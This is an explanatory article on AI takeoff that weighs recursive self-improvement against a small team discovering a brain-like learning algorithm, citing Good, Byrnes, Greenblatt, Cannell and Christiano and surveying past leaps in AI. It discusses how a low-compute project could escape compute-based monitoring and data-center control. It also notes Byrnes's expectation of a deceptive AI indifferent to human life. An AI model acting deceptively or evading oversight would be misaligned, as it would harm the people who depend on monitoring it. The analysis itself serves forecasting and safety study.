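# Could a small team's new learning algorithm overtake automated AI research?

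## What are the two routes to a rapid rise in AI ability?

In research on the future of artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* means the transition from AI at about the human level to *superintelligence*, AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In most forecasts of a fast takeoff, it begins at a few companies with very large computers, where AI systems gradually take over the work of improving AI. Others think a handful of people could find a much better way for machines to learn, and reach superintelligence without waiting for AI systems to take over that work.

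### What goes into a trained model

An AI model is a mathematical formula containing adjustable numbers, which engineers call parameters. Training is the process of setting those numbers.

Suppose a model predicts an apartment's sale price by multiplying its floor area by a single parameter, the price per square foot. Its *training data* are three sales: 500 square feet for $150,000, 800 for $240,000 and 1,000 for $300,000. Its *learning algorithm*, the procedure by which a system changes itself in response to data, is to predict the price of one sale, calculate the error per square foot, and correct the parameter by half that error. If the parameter starts at $100, the model predicts $50,000 for the smallest apartment. That is $200 per square foot too low, so the parameter rises by $100 to $200. The next two sales raise it to $250 and then $275. After ten corrections, made by cycling through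 the three sales, the parameter is within 20 cents of the right answer, $300.

*Training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic done in training. Each correction here takes five operations (multiply, subtract, divide, halve, add), so ten corrections take 50. Researchers call each operation a FLOP.

More compute would bring this model closer to $300, but once it got there, further compute wouldn't help. More data, say from other neighborhoods, would make its predictions hold more widely. A better algorithm could get $300 in one operation by dividing the first price by the first floor area. The old procedure needs about 50 operations to do nearly as well, so the *compute-equivalent gain* (how many times more training compute the old method needs to match the new one) is about 50. This shortcut works only because the prices are exactly proportional to floor area, but real improvements in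 AI also achieve similar results with less compute.

The design of the model is also part of the learning algorithm. For example, large apartments often cost less per square foot than small ones. A model whose only parameter is the price per square foot can't represent this, however much data and compute it is trained with. So a new algorithm can either achieve existing results with less data or compute, or achieve results that weren't possible before.

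A large language model (LLM), the dominant kind of AI in 2026, has billions of parameters. Engineers first train it to predict text, then adjust it with further training. They can improve it by *scaling*, which means using more compute, data and parameters with broadly the same algorithm, or by improving the algorithm. Both routes to a rapid takeoff depend heavily on better algorithms, and the disagreement is over whether automated AI research or a small team will find them.

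### The automation route

The idea that machines might improve machines dates back to at least 1959, when the British statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "explosion" of machine design in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its standard form. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would end up far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Good argued that people would then never need to invent anything else, provided the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

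In 1962, B. V. Bowden argued on British television that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, because people can already make human brains by having children. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He was betting that scaling up the machine would make it more intelligent, but he offered little evidence for this.

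The paper's famous intelligence explosion starts only once people have built the first machine. Good thought they would need to understand the brain or human thought better than they did at the time to build it. He expected the machine to be a vast artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, a whole brain might cost $100 billion.

Today's companies plan to start the loop with systems that are good at AI research, even if they can't beat people at everything. Each improvement should then help with the next. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this growing delegation of research work "AI R&D automation", and calls the extreme case, in which no human intervention is needed, "recursive self-improvement".

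According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the maker of ChatGPT reached its goal of an automated research "intern" by September 2026. The intern is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) described as a system able to set its own research questions. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* that, given enough compute, the trend leads to a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. The company says that it isn't there yet and that the outcome is not inevitable. Still, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a better than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

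Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's own estimate (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Progress is very uneven. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about three times in May 2025 to about 52 times by April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. But the goal and scoring method in that test are already set. When Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to come up with their own new training technique, the best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement from a recent human invention. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the company's agents write.

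If that gap closes, whether progress then runs away depends mostly on how much extra research effort improves the algorithms. The threshold given in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* is that doubling research effort, with the number of chips unchanged, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, whose extra effort produces the next doubling. If it doesn't, each round adds less than the one before and progress slows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls the runaway case a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software ever faster without needing more chips.

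The automation route favors whoever already has the most chips, because both the automated researchers and the experiments run on them. OpenAI says compute is a limiting factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks go away. Anthropic argues that research progress at large scale depends mostly on tools and resources. In its view, ideas that change the paradigm, such as the Transformer (the network design behind all current frontier models), come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is now very good at this work.

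This is a reasonable description of most AI research, but it leaves a gap, which Anthropic acknowledges. If the returns to scaling flatten, further progress might require a new idea, perhaps a design that replaces the Transformer. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because progress has not slowed so far on any ability it can measure. But its argument does not rule out that the next big idea could come before a stall, or that people could have it rather than an AI system.

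### The bypass

A *bypass* is a takeoff that begins before AI research has become largely automated, because people found a much better learning algorithm.

In one possible scenario, a few researchers, at a company, at a university or on their own, spend years testing an unfashionable algorithm on small models, with unremarkable results. Then some change makes it work, and a system using the algorithm learns far more from the same data and compute, or learns things that LLMs can't. The researchers, or someone who has read their paper, then train a larger version that passes the human level at a wide range of intellectual work while most AI research elsewhere still depends on people.

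The leap can happen without a feedback loop running first, though one could easily follow. A system that outdoes people at intellectual work will also outdo them at AI research, and Good's argument then applies unchanged. Good's own story is closer to a bypass than to the plans of OpenAI or Anthropic, because in it people get the decisive insight by studying the brain, and machines take over design only afterwards. Some researchers still reason this way and treat the human brain as proof that a far better learning algorithm exists.

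Discussions of takeoff often leave out the possibility that a few people could jump ahead of the trend with a new idea. 80,000 Hours, for example, sorts the people who have thought most about takeoff into two camps. One expects steady progress until AI systems take over algorithm research, and then an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. The other expects 5 to 20 years of gradual acceleration, driven by chips and robots. Both camps expect the acceleration to come from AI that can already do the work of human employees.

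### Who finds the method, and how much compute it needs

Automated research could also find a completely new learning algorithm, and an algorithm discovered by people could still need an enormous computer. So it helps to separate the two questions.

| | Needs little compute | Needs much compute |
|---|---|---|
| **People find the method** | Bypass. The discoverers can train the system themselves. | Bypass. The discoverers need a large company or a government to train the system. |
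| **AI systems find the method** | No bypass. Automated research produces a method that almost anyone can then use. | No bypass. Automated research pays off mainly for the owners of large data centers. |

"Compute" in the table means the amount of computation needed to train a system to the point where takeoff begins. Trying out the idea may take much less. "Little" means an amount a small team could buy or rent from its own budget at the time, and "much" means anything beyond that.

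Good's $100 billion brain belongs at the top right, and the main plans of OpenAI and Anthropic at the bottom right. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is aiming for the bottom left. It wants AI systems to redesign AI development under tight limits on resources, as an alternative to brute-force scaling. In 2024, with Oxford and Cambridge, it had an LLM write and select candidate training methods over many generations. The LLM found DiscoPOP, a method for adjusting models to human preferences. This is one component of a learning algorithm and a long way from a new paradigm.

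Some cases will be hard to place, because researchers now use AI for almost everything. The sensible test is who came up with the approach. If a person did, the discovery belongs to people, even when AI agents wrote all the code and ran every experiment. Anthropic has described a case that falls on the other side. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, but the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, so the method counts as theirs. (It did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.)

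The top left cell matters most for warning and control. A project that needs a lot of compute has to acquire enough chips, electricity and money that other people notice, and the data center's owner can refuse to host it. A small team with a method that needs little compute avoids both constraints. The signals now offered to the public wouldn't reveal its work either. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their compute. These measures are useful for understanding Anthropic, but they would show nothing unusual if the decisive work were happening in someone's home.

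AISI warns that even automated research at known companies could make AI progress too fast for evaluators to measure and safeguard in time. Evaluators at least know which companies to watch in that case.

A method that needs little computing power would also arrive when large data centers already exist. Once it got out, their owners could train a far bigger version or run a great many copies without building anything first. The bottom left cell shares this danger, but there widespread automation of research would have come first, and outsiders would have had some chance to notice it.

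### What counts as a step change, and what counts as small

Past leaps in AI are the best evidence of how likely a bypass is, but it is easy to count them in a way that favors one side. Here, a *step change* means either a jump well ahead of the earlier trend on a recognized measure or the first success at a kind of task that earlier methods could not do.

A step change has to be ahead of the trend, and the trend is already steep. Anthropic measures the software tasks its models can complete by how long they would take a human, and cites figures of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The length has recently doubled roughly every four months. A model that handled 24-hour tasks four months after the 12-hour one would be impressive but on schedule. One that handled 192-hour tasks by then would be a step change, because it would be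 a year early. A method that only reaches an old score for less money has a compute-equivalent gain, and becomes a step change when somebody spends the savings on a system that breaks the trend.

A *small team* is about ten people or fewer who originate a method. Engineers who later scale it up don't count toward that number, even if there are hundreds of them. The record lists separately how much compute the team could use.

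Many small teams have access to a lot of computing power, though people often picture a few friends with a few graphics cards. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and several other top researchers left to found the startup Discovery Loop, with computing power from Google and a plan to automate AI research. Founders with that backing and that plan are not attempting a bypass. Likewise, if small teams had started every past leap in AI, that would be good evidence that a small team will start the next one, but very little evidence about whether it could complete the leap on a small computer.

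## Why do some researchers expect a small team to get there first?

The fullest recent case for a bypass is *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superintelligence.) Byrnes expects a small group to build superintelligence with very little computing power, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. He thinks such a system would be deceptive and indifferent to human life unless somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough first, and he hopes the people trying to build it keep failing until then. He estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance disagree with him and think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

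Byrnes argues that the human brain contains a general learning algorithm simple enough for people to discover, and that LLMs don't have it and never will. In his view, whoever discovers it will need very little compute to train a human-level system, and very little further research to get from there to superintelligence. Several of his critics accept the claim about the brain but reject the rest.

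### The brain as proof

People rely on the cortex, the wrinkled outer layer of the brain, to see, speak, plan and reason. Byrnes describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks every part runs more or less the same learning algorithm, and that each part starts out random and gains knowledge through experience.

Readers who doubt this can still accept the weaker claim that the brain as a whole runs a general learning algorithm whose description isn't very long. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information, and only a few million years of evolution separate human brains from those of our common ancestor with chimpanzees. With this one design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with survival on the African savannah.

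Nobody knows how the neocortex works. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories about what its six layers do. If one of these theories were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into software that talks and reasons, but the existing simulations are toy models with no practical use. Byrnes concludes that a big discovery about learning has yet to be made.

Byrnes expects that discovery to change how AI takes on new jobs. A company that wants an LLM to run restaurants might collect emails and files from many restaurant owners, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practice in. A person who opens a restaurant does neither and learns along the way. Similarly, someone who has never operated a particular robot by remote control gets much better at it within a few hours, without anyone running a research project first. He thinks a brain-like AI would learn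 new work the same way.

### What LLMs are missing, according to Byrnes

Byrnes thought LLMs get almost all their ability from imitating human text. If Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she will probably ask what he means. An LLM trained on Bob's remark becomes more likely to repeat it in a similar context. Imitation gives a model a lot of ability quickly, but Byrnes thought it was naturally limited to what people already know. People can go past that limit. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a grammatical language created a new sign language, whereas an LLM trained on text without any grammar would not invent one.

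Byrnes's test for human-level AI is whether it can write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. He expected that LLMs would never pass this test, no matter what further training or supporting software they were given. He said he would not defend this claim in the essay, so it is a premise of the argument, and it can be checked against events since then.

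### How little compute?

Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming GPU (the graphics chip in a home computer) would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed. He expects training to take 1,000 times less compute than the LLMs of 2022. OpenAI used about 2×10²⁵ operations (FLOP) to train GPT-4, mostly in that year, so the new system would need about 2×10²². At 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of a high-end GPU, training would take nearly eight months on one chip and a little over three weeks on ten. Byrnes thinks researchers would in practice use at least ten data-center chips, which are easy to rent.

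His figure comes from his own opinions about what the brain computes, and other people arrive at larger ones. A commenter on the essay put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3×10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. Jacob Cannell, an engineer, expects human-level training to take more, 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second at its synapses, the connections between neurons, which gives 10²³ operations over the roughly one billion (10⁹) seconds a person takes to reach the age of 32. His estimate for training is higher because GPUs handle the brain's sparse connections badly and are slow at fetching data from memory.

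The table converts these estimates into costs at the commenter's 2025 price, and into time on ten high-end GPUs running at full speed, which real chips don't reach.

| Estimate for human-level training | Compute (FLOP) | Cost | Time on ten GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2×10²² | $13,000 | 3 weeks |
| One human lifetime | 3×10²³ | $200,000 | 1 year |
| Cannell, low end | 10²⁴ | $670,000 | 3 years |
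| Cannell, high end | 10²⁶ | $67 million | 300 years |

A small team could afford one human lifetime's worth of compute, and with some funding could afford the low end of Cannell's range. It would need a rich backer for the high end. But these costs cover only one successful run by a team that already has the right algorithm. A hundred full-size attempts, each using a human lifetime's worth of compute, would cost $20 million.

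A lifetime may also be the wrong yardstick. Babies start with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and another commenter asked why researchers wouldn't have to repeat some of that search. The reply was that evolution is extremely wasteful, but that both a lifetime and evolution deserve some weight as yardsticks. This is fair, so $200,000 is better read as a plausible low figure than as a forecast.

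### From useless to superintelligent

Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI will look irrelevant for a long time and then improve abruptly. He guesses that once it does anything that seems impressive and on the way to human-level AI, reaching superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. By contrast, he says, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which a leading company automates its research. He expects the change from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence to take zero to two calendar years. At the low end, a single training run would go from one to the other within a week.

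The main reason is that a system that doesn't copy people has to develop language and understanding by itself, and it has to do something LLMs can't before anyone pays attention to it. Byrnes can't think of any obstacle to superintelligence that wouldn't already have stopped the system from getting that far. He compares it to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes little more.

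Many easy improvements would also remain at the human level. Developers could add neurons, run the system faster, or make copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers whose findings would now make sense.

Byrnes expects a sharp takeoff even without self-improvement. He explains the difference with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014): the speed at which AI improves equals the effort going into it divided by how hard it is to improve. If the gap takes 20 person-years to cross, ten people can cross it in two years without help from AI. If it takes a million person-years, crossing it in two years requires the equivalent of half a million researchers, which only automation could supply. Byrnes agrees that AI would at some point become good enough to improve itself, but thinks this would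 only shorten the end of an already short period.

The two years to superintelligence begin when the new method is about to become impressive, and Byrnes guessed in 2025 that this would take another 5 to 25 years. One commenter thought even this was too soon because neuroscientists have long searched for the brain's core algorithm without success. The lifetime-compute estimate was a reply to that objection. Researchers have only recently been able to run experiments that use as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, so their earlier failures are weaker evidence than they seem that the algorithm is hard to find. Even so, the person who made the estimate gave only about a 20% chance of human-level AI within a decade if current progress fizzled.

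Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) gets a similar range without using neuroscience. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. Under this rule, a method that has been dominant for T years has a T/(T + t) chance of staying dominant for at least t more, and so a 25% chance of being replaced within T/3 years. The Transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally big advance within three years, and the same chance of an advance as big as deep learning within about five. The rule applies equally to an advance that needs a giant data center, so it supports Byrnes only on timing.

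### The older form of the view

Byrnes is reviving an old idea. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated it with the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky argued that one project could find a few deep insights into intelligence, build an AI that improved itself, and pull far ahead of the world before anyone else could catch up. This scenario is nicknamed "brain in a box in a basement". Hanson thought that intelligence depends much more on a large stock of knowledge and many modest improvements than on a few insights. He expected many groups to make those improvements and to buy or copy them from each other. Growth might speed up enormously, as it did after farming and industry arrived, but no small group would pull far ahead of the rest.

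Yudkowsky developed his side in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The paper's central question is how much more intelligent a system becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution. Human brains are only about three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and he saw no sign that each further gain in intelligence had required more evolution than the last. He took this to mean that the gains don't drop off steeply near the human level.

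Byrnes reaches the same conclusion but thinks the emphasis on self-improvement is misplaced. In his view, an AI would become excellent at AI research through a general competence that also made it excellent at everything else. By then, the leap that people disagree about would already have happened.

Developments since 2008 have weakened the case for a small team. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has long argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff, wrote that the idea of a small group suddenly taking over the world now looked "even more improbable and crazy" than during the debate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, was milder in his comments on Byrnes's essay. People who expected gradual progress correctly predicted huge investment in AI before superintelligence, while people who expected a sudden jump made almost no prediction about investment. Greenblatt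 counts this as about 2:1 evidence for gradual progress. By that ratio, someone who gave the two views even odds should now give the sudden one 33%, and someone who was 90% sure of it should still be about 82% sure.

### Wouldn't someone have found it already?

A much better learning algorithm would be worth a fortune, and thousands of capable people would like to find one. Byrnes concedes that such a profitable breakthrough rarely goes undiscovered for years. His examples of it happening include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat, which aren't very convincing because nobody was spending billions of dollars to find them. Nuclear chain reactions are a better comparison. Physicists had to understand the atomic nucleus before they could produce one, and researchers may have to understand the cortex before they can build brain-like AI. Byrnes also cites the computer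 scientist Judea Pearl's simple framework for reasoning about cause and effect, which followed decades of confusion.

Cannell makes a stronger version of the objection. Evolution repeatedly produced similar neural circuits in separate lineages, and AI researchers have now reached much the same solution, large neural networks. A design that is many times better would have to be very different from anything either process has found, and each further year of smooth progress makes it less likely that such a design exists. Newer designs match the Transformer without clearly beating it, which might be evidence for Cannell's view, or those designs might all share one limitation.

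But Byrnes only needs a design that is about as good as the brain and runs cheaply on ordinary chips. Cannell agrees that the brain is very efficient, but he thinks that today's AI already uses the brain's main trick and that a GPU is a poor substitute for the brain's hardware. Yudkowsky has argued that chips have the advantage over neurons because they can do a billion steps in sequence per second and neurons only about 100, so a good engineer should need fewer operations than the brain does. Cannell replies that a chip doing one thing at a time leaves nearly all of its circuits idle. Modern AI chips are fast because they do many things at once, as brains do.

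### What could keep progress smooth?

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is the best-known argument for gradual change. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that has already had large effects. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

This applies to a brain-like algorithm too. Developers could make up for the flaws of an early version by making it larger, running it faster and running more copies. It would then be useful, expensive and hard to miss well before anyone had a version that ran on a gaming GPU.

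Byrnes replies that some bottleneck would have to let the method do impressive things yet keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't see what that bottleneck would be.

Greenblatt replies that an early version might be inefficient, needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts, and that bringing this down to one lifetime could take years of ordinary research. At the 2025 price, 1,000 lifetimes would cost about $200 million, which a big company could afford but a small team couldn't. Greenblatt therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Humans could still have discovered the method, but outsiders would have had more chance to see it coming.

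Greenblatt also expects developers to mix the new method with imitation of human text, because that would give them useful results sooner. Byrnes thinks this would backfire, just as Alice would probably learn less if a device in her brain made her repeat whatever Bob said. But developers wouldn't have to use human data that crudely, and Greenblatt points out that people already learn a great deal from each other.

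Both appeal to Go, and their disagreement here is quantitative. By Greenblatt's rough estimate, each tenfold increase in compute moved AlphaZero up by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. Going from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to far beyond the best human (7.5) would then take roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. He expects LLM-like systems to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when they are close to the best humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute. Byrnes's takeoff requires a new algorithm that improves at least as quickly with compute as AlphaZero did. Greenblatt thinks this is possible, and that AI could then pass through the human range in months or even weeks.

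Go is a favorable example, though. Cannell notes that AlphaZero trained on thousands of specialized chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime. It did not learn more from each game than people do. Go is also a very small environment with fixed rules, where a program can play millions of games without risk, while a system learning to run a company has no comparable way to practice.

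Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips would take its AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. This is a much narrower event than Byrnes's forecast, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt gave a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there would be a sudden jump from any source worth at least two years of normal AI progress. He thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate that possibility.

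### Is the brain's algorithm really simple?

A short algorithm can still take a long time to find. Greenblatt thinks someone could explain the core of a modern LLM in a 30-page guide, yet it took researchers many years to develop it. He also suspects the brain is much more complicated than an LLM.

Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on about 20 separate innovations, which would easily fit in the genome. Evolution works by small changes, so each innovation was probably useful when it appeared. An AI with half of them should therefore work to some degree, and finding the rest could take years.

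One reply to this drew an analogy with the steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but somebody who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Researchers who copy the brain may be in the same position. Byrnes himself accepts that partial versions will exist, but says hardly anyone will care because they will do nothing that LLMs can't already do better. This explains well why outsiders might not notice the early stages. It doesn't explain why the last few innovations should be quicker to find than the earlier ones, and that gap is the weakest part of his case for 0 to 30 person-years.

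The missing piece also may not be in the cortex. A commenter who had modeled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, thought that the cortex does roughly what a Transformer does, perhaps more efficiently, and that LLMs lack equivalents of the parts of the brain beneath it. If so, the next big advance might be an LLM with some additions, which the companies that already have the best LLMs would be well placed to build.

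### Have LLMs stalled?

Byrnes wrote in June 2025 that the world would find out quite soon whether LLMs could go all the way. *A Bear Case*, another forecast from 2025, predicted that even GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring only subtle conveniences and meaningless jumps on benchmarks, and that training LLMs by reward would not help much outside areas where answers are easy to check. The first prediction looks wrong so far, since the software tasks that Anthropic's models can complete became about eight times longer in the following year. The second has held up better, since many of the most striking results have been in software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

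One of those results bears directly on Byrnes's essay, which had used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a valuable discovery can stay out of reach for a long time. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and nobody had proved it despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes thought companies might have solved it if they had spent billions of dollars on it, as they had on AI, but that this was not certain. He added that a proof could be hard to find without being complicated, because many proofs are elegant in hindsight.

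Seventeen months later, on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

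The proof is evidence against Byrnes's claim that LLMs have a ceiling at existing human knowledge, at least in mathematics, because no human knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Progress was also strikingly fast. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis but had found a related result along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (2026) then judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution than a week earlier. The proof came about three months later.

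It also makes the hypothesis a poor example of a simple idea that is hard to find. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Lean code runs to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that written versions took up more than 250,000 pages. Somebody may still find a short proof.

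Part of Byrnes's point still holds. Generations of brilliant people missed a proof for 167 years, so the lack of a brain-like algorithm today is still only weak evidence that none exists. But an LLM played a large part in finding the proof, which favors the automation route.

It is hard to say how large a part the human expert played. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) observed that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. In *No. 035*, Torres (2026) also describes months of repeated work with an expert. But Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

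A mathematician or an AI can use Lean to check each step of a proof, but no program can check whether a new learning algorithm will lead to superintelligence. Researchers have to train systems to find out, and a method that works on small models can fail on large ones, as happened to the supervision method that Anthropic's Claude agents devised. The proof also isn't evidence that an LLM can found a company and run it alone.

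In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes said that he used to predict LLMs would plateau, but that "plateau" was the wrong word. Chess engines haven't plateaued, since they keep getting better at chess. He means that in some ways LLMs will never be as capable as the human brain or the AI that comes after them. He expects them to struggle more the further a task is from anything people have done or written about. When pressed on whether LLMs had come further than he expected, he said he had never had a strong view but supposed he was surprised. He still thought his estimate of the remaining research was right. In a July 2026 addition to the essay, he argued that the long series of gains in LLM efficiency came from features of LLMs that a brain-like AI wouldn't share.

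The new wording is easier to defend but harder to test, because whenever LLMs succeed at something new, one can say they were always going to improve on that dimension. The company test is still useful here because it is concrete, but a bypass depends more narrowly on whether LLMs can do most of the work of AI research. Byrnes doubts they can. He expects them to remain helpful tools for human researchers, like a search engine or a programming library. He adds that he wouldn't much care if they did find the new algorithm, since the world would be just as dangerous afterwards.

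Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years puts the new algorithm somewhere between 2030 and 2050, though he rules nothing out. If OpenAI comes anywhere near its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, then on Byrnes's dates automated research will probably arrive first, and there will be no bypass. His scenario can happen on his timetable only if LLMs fall short at AI research itself.

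## Which past leaps in AI began with a small team?

Byrnes's forecast would be more believable if small teams had usually started the big advances in AI. Seven famous advances allow a rough check: the backgammon program TD-Gammon, the image classifier AlexNet, the Transformer, the board-game program AlphaZero, the language model GPT-3, diffusion models that generate images, and LLMs trained to reason.

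For each leap, it helps to know how many people originated the method, who employed them, how much compute they used, how much the method improved results on a named measure, and how long the idea took to catch on. That time is counted here from the first publication of the core idea until the method became standard in a field or reached millions of people, though both dates are judgment calls.

### Three leaps on small machines

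Around 1990, most people who wrote game-playing programs thought a strong program needed human knowledge, so they asked experts which features of a position matter or trained a network to copy expert moves. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, tried to do without either method. Tesauro worked alone at IBM on a small neural network that estimated each side's chance of winning from a backgammon position. The program played both sides, always choosing the move that led to the best estimate for the side moving. Its parameters started out random, so it played randomly at first.

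Richard Sutton published the learning algorithm in 1988 and worked at GTE Laboratories, according to Tech Monitor. The algorithm learns from the difference between one estimate and the next. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning, and one move later gives White 70%. The second estimate is probably more accurate because it is closer to the end of the game, so the algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the first estimate a little. It also raises the estimates for earlier positions, by an amount that shrinks 30% with each step back. After the last move, the algorithm uses the actual result in place of the next estimate.

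Tesauro's largest network played 200,000 games against itself in two weeks on one workstation. It won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a typical commercial backgammon program of the time. An identical network trained on a human expert's choices won 59.4%, and Tesauro thought a human expert would win about 75%. The self-trained network had about 8,000 parameters and scored about 20 possible moves per turn, so its training probably took a little under 10¹³ FLOP. OpenAI used about two trillion times as much compute to train GPT-4.

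Later versions of TD-Gammon added hand-made features and a short search through possible replies (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*). The first of these lost 13 points in 51 games against some of the world's best players, the second lost 7 in 38, and the third lost 1 in 40. Top players changed their opening moves after studying the program's choices.

The method then spread slowly. Tesauro suspected that backgammon was unusually well suited to it. The dice ensure that a program sees many different positions, and a small change in position usually makes only a small change in the chance of winning. Simple rules such as "don't leave single pieces exposed" already produce decent play, which gives the network something to build on. In chess and Go, the value of a piece depends much more on where the other pieces are. Neural networks trained by trial and error became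 a major part of AI only around 2015, 27 years after Sutton's paper, when DeepMind, a company owned by Google, used a relative of Sutton's algorithm to learn dozens of Atari video games.

AlexNet had an even longer history behind it but took off immediately. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a network for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. All three were at the University of Toronto. In the yearly ImageNet contest, where a program gets five guesses per photograph, their entry was wrong 15.3% of the time and the runner-up 26.2%. The winning error rate had fallen only from 28.2% to 25.8% the year before, so this was more than four years of progress in one. (The winning entry averaged seven networks. One network alone was wrong about 18% of the time, which would still have won easily.)

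Almost every ingredient already existed:

| Ingredient | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image | Fukushima, 1980; LeCun and colleagues, 1989 |
| Backpropagation | Calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error | Older, but popular after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 |
| Rectified linear units | Simple artificial neurons that make training faster | Older, but popular after Nair and Hinton, 2010 |
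| Dropout | Switches off random neurons in training, which reduces memorization | Hinton's group, 2012 |
| Training on GPUs | Does thousands of calculations at once | Several groups in the 2000s; a Swiss group won image contests this way in 2011 |
| ImageNet | Supplies 1.2 million labeled training photographs | Fei-Fei Li's group, 2009 |

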